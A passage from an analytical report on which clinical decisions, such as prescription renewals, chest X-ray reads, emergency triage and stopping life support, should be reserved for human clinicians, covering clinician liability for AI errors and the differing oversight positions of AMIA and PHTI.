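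The access argument is a strong reason not to reserve diagnosis for humans, but a weak reason not to reserve the withdrawal of life support, because a hospital that can keep someone on a ventilator already has doctors and nurses at the bedside. A short list of reserved decisions would cause few deaths if it included only decisions made where clinicians are already present.

### Who is liable when a reviewer misses an error?

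A clinician who approves an AI's output may also take on the legal blame for it. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did and that opinion has a logical basis, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. This test developed for decisions doctors made themselves, and it fits poorly when a doctor can't see how the software reached its answer.

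Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI and has physicians check its output instead of assessing patients themselves. Because checking is quicker, the clinic gives each physician more patients. The physicians soon have no time to question the AI, but they remain the obvious people to blame when it is wrong. Giorgetti and colleagues call someone in this position a "liability sponge", and Jia and colleagues call them a "liability sink". Because a physician can take the blame, companies and hospitals have a reason to want her signature even if she never catches an error.

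Several proposals would move the liability. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility by role. Developers would be responsible for the intended use, known limitations and updates; hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring; and clinicians for interpreting the output for their own patients. A physician would then not be responsible for a faulty update she had no way to detect.

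Berz would shift part of the burden to the institutions that design, approve and endorse AI. In her view, doctors have no duty to use or rely on an AI unless their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice, even if the AI is more accurate on average. She also argues that if a company or hospital fails to keep or disclose records under its control, courts may draw conclusions against it. This would help injured patients, who must prove their case but rarely have access to the software's records.

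PHTI suggests that developers may have to accept liability for what AI does when it acts alone. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But Utah also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it keeps to the contract, a protection that physicians in ordinary practice don't have, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Jia and colleagues warn that if the treating clinician is removed, clinicians who audit cases for the device maker could become the new liability sinks.

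### Applying the criteria to four decisions

| Criterion | Renewing a blood-pressure drug | Reporting a normal chest X-ray | Emergency advice by phone | Stopping life-sustaining treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Usually small, occasionally fatal | Delayed treatment, sometimes for cancer | Possibly death within hours | Death |
| Chance to undo it | Good if someone notices early | Fair if someone notices early | Poor after a few hours | None |
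| Similarity to tested cases | High for stable patients | High with similar patients and equipment | Varies from call to call | Low, with no agreed right answer |
| Able reviewer in time | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Yes |
| Errors visible later | With blood tests and pressure readings | With follow-up of later diagnoses | With access to hospital records | Rarely |

#### Renewing a stable blood-pressure drug

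Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called Utah's pilot "a dangerous first step", according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told the magazine that he doesn't think renewing prescriptions is "necessarily a risky" task. Both could be right, because the risk may depend on the patient.

A visit to renew a prescription can also reveal other problems. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, which the clinician then assesses. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that patients who skip the visit may also miss preventive care. But ordinary care doesn't set a high standard, since PHTI reports that only one in four US patients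 with high blood pressure has it under control.

The criteria support ending case-by-case review of renewals for patients whose records show they are stable, once the AI has performed well enough on such renewals. For lisinopril, the records would need to show a recent blood-pressure reading, a recent kidney test, and no pregnancy or recent hospital stay. A physician would handle everyone else. The service would also need access to hospital records, because a kidney test from three months earlier would not have protected the woman in the example, whose kidneys got worse after that.

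#### Reporting a normal chest X-ray

Of the four decisions, this one has the strongest case for leaving out the clinician. The task is narrow, and a hospital can test the AI on its own patients and equipment. In the Danish study, ChestLink missed far fewer abnormal X-rays than the hospitals' original reports did, though a hospital would still need to know how serious the AI's misses were.

A radiologist should still read the X-ray if the patient's symptoms, such as coughing up blood, make a normal result suspicious, and should also read a random sample of the others. Hospitals may save less time than they expect, because normal images are usually the quickest to read. Jia and colleagues add that trainees who see few normal cases may lose their sense of what is normal and start to over-diagnose.

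#### Telling a caller whether to go to an emergency department

When an AI tells callers whether they need emergency care, the need for human review should depend on its advice. It should send a caller to the emergency department without waiting for review, because someone having a heart attack could die during the wait. Wrongly telling a caller to stay at home is more dangerous than wrongly sending them in, so a nurse or doctor should confirm advice to stay at home, at least for symptoms such as chest pain. The service would also have to track false alarms, which fill emergency departments with people who don't need them.

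ChatGPT Health performed poorly on emergencies, which is a strong reason not to let it reassure callers without human review. But a service should measure how many of these errors its nurses catch before relying on their review.

Brown and Yamoah report that phone chatbots in Ghana may be the only triage some users get before deciding whether to see anyone. A chatbot there could send everyone with a dangerous symptom to the nearest clinic, but if the clinic is a day's journey away, a false alarm would make someone travel that far unnecessarily.

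#### Stopping life-sustaining treatment

Stopping a ventilator can't be undone, and the outcome rarely shows whether the decision was right. A patient who depends on the ventilator will probably die when doctors remove it, even if she would have recovered with more time. An AI trained on records of such deaths may learn that patients like her always die, and its predictions will then seem accurate because doctors act on them by stopping treatment.

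The decision also depends on what the patient would want, which she may have told her family or written in an advance directive. An AI could estimate her chance of recovery or find the directive in her records, but a physician should discuss the choice with her or her family and take responsibility for it. Approving an AI's recommendation isn't enough, because a physician who sees "stop treatment" before forming a judgment may anchor on it.

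### Where the main positions agree and disagree

Supporters and critics of autonomous AI largely agree that a human signature alone doesn't make an automated decision safe. *Beyond Automation* argues that regulators shouldn't assign responsibility by adding a human signature at the end of an automated process. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, calls human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. AMIA and PHTI want stronger evidence for riskier uses and monitoring after an AI enters service.

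AMIA and PHTI's participants disagree about who should make final clinical decisions. AMIA wants qualified people to make them, with AI as a support tool. PHTI's participants want regulation to allow AI more autonomy, and they would judge an AI against the care available locally. By that standard, an AI that is worse than a good specialist could still be acceptable where there is no specialist.

PHTI's participants also disagreed about which patients should come first. Starting with low-risk patients limits the harm from early mistakes. But people with complex illnesses or little access to care may have the most to gain, and results from healthier patients may not apply to them.

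AMIA and PHTI also disagree about who should do the monitoring. PHTI thinks people can't review every chatbot message or every step an autonomous AI takes, so it wants AI to help check them. AMIA wants humans to review an AI's explanations and documentation, and would not leave this entirely to a second AI. Researchers could test part of this dispute by planting errors in an AI's output and comparing how many of them human and AI monitors catch.
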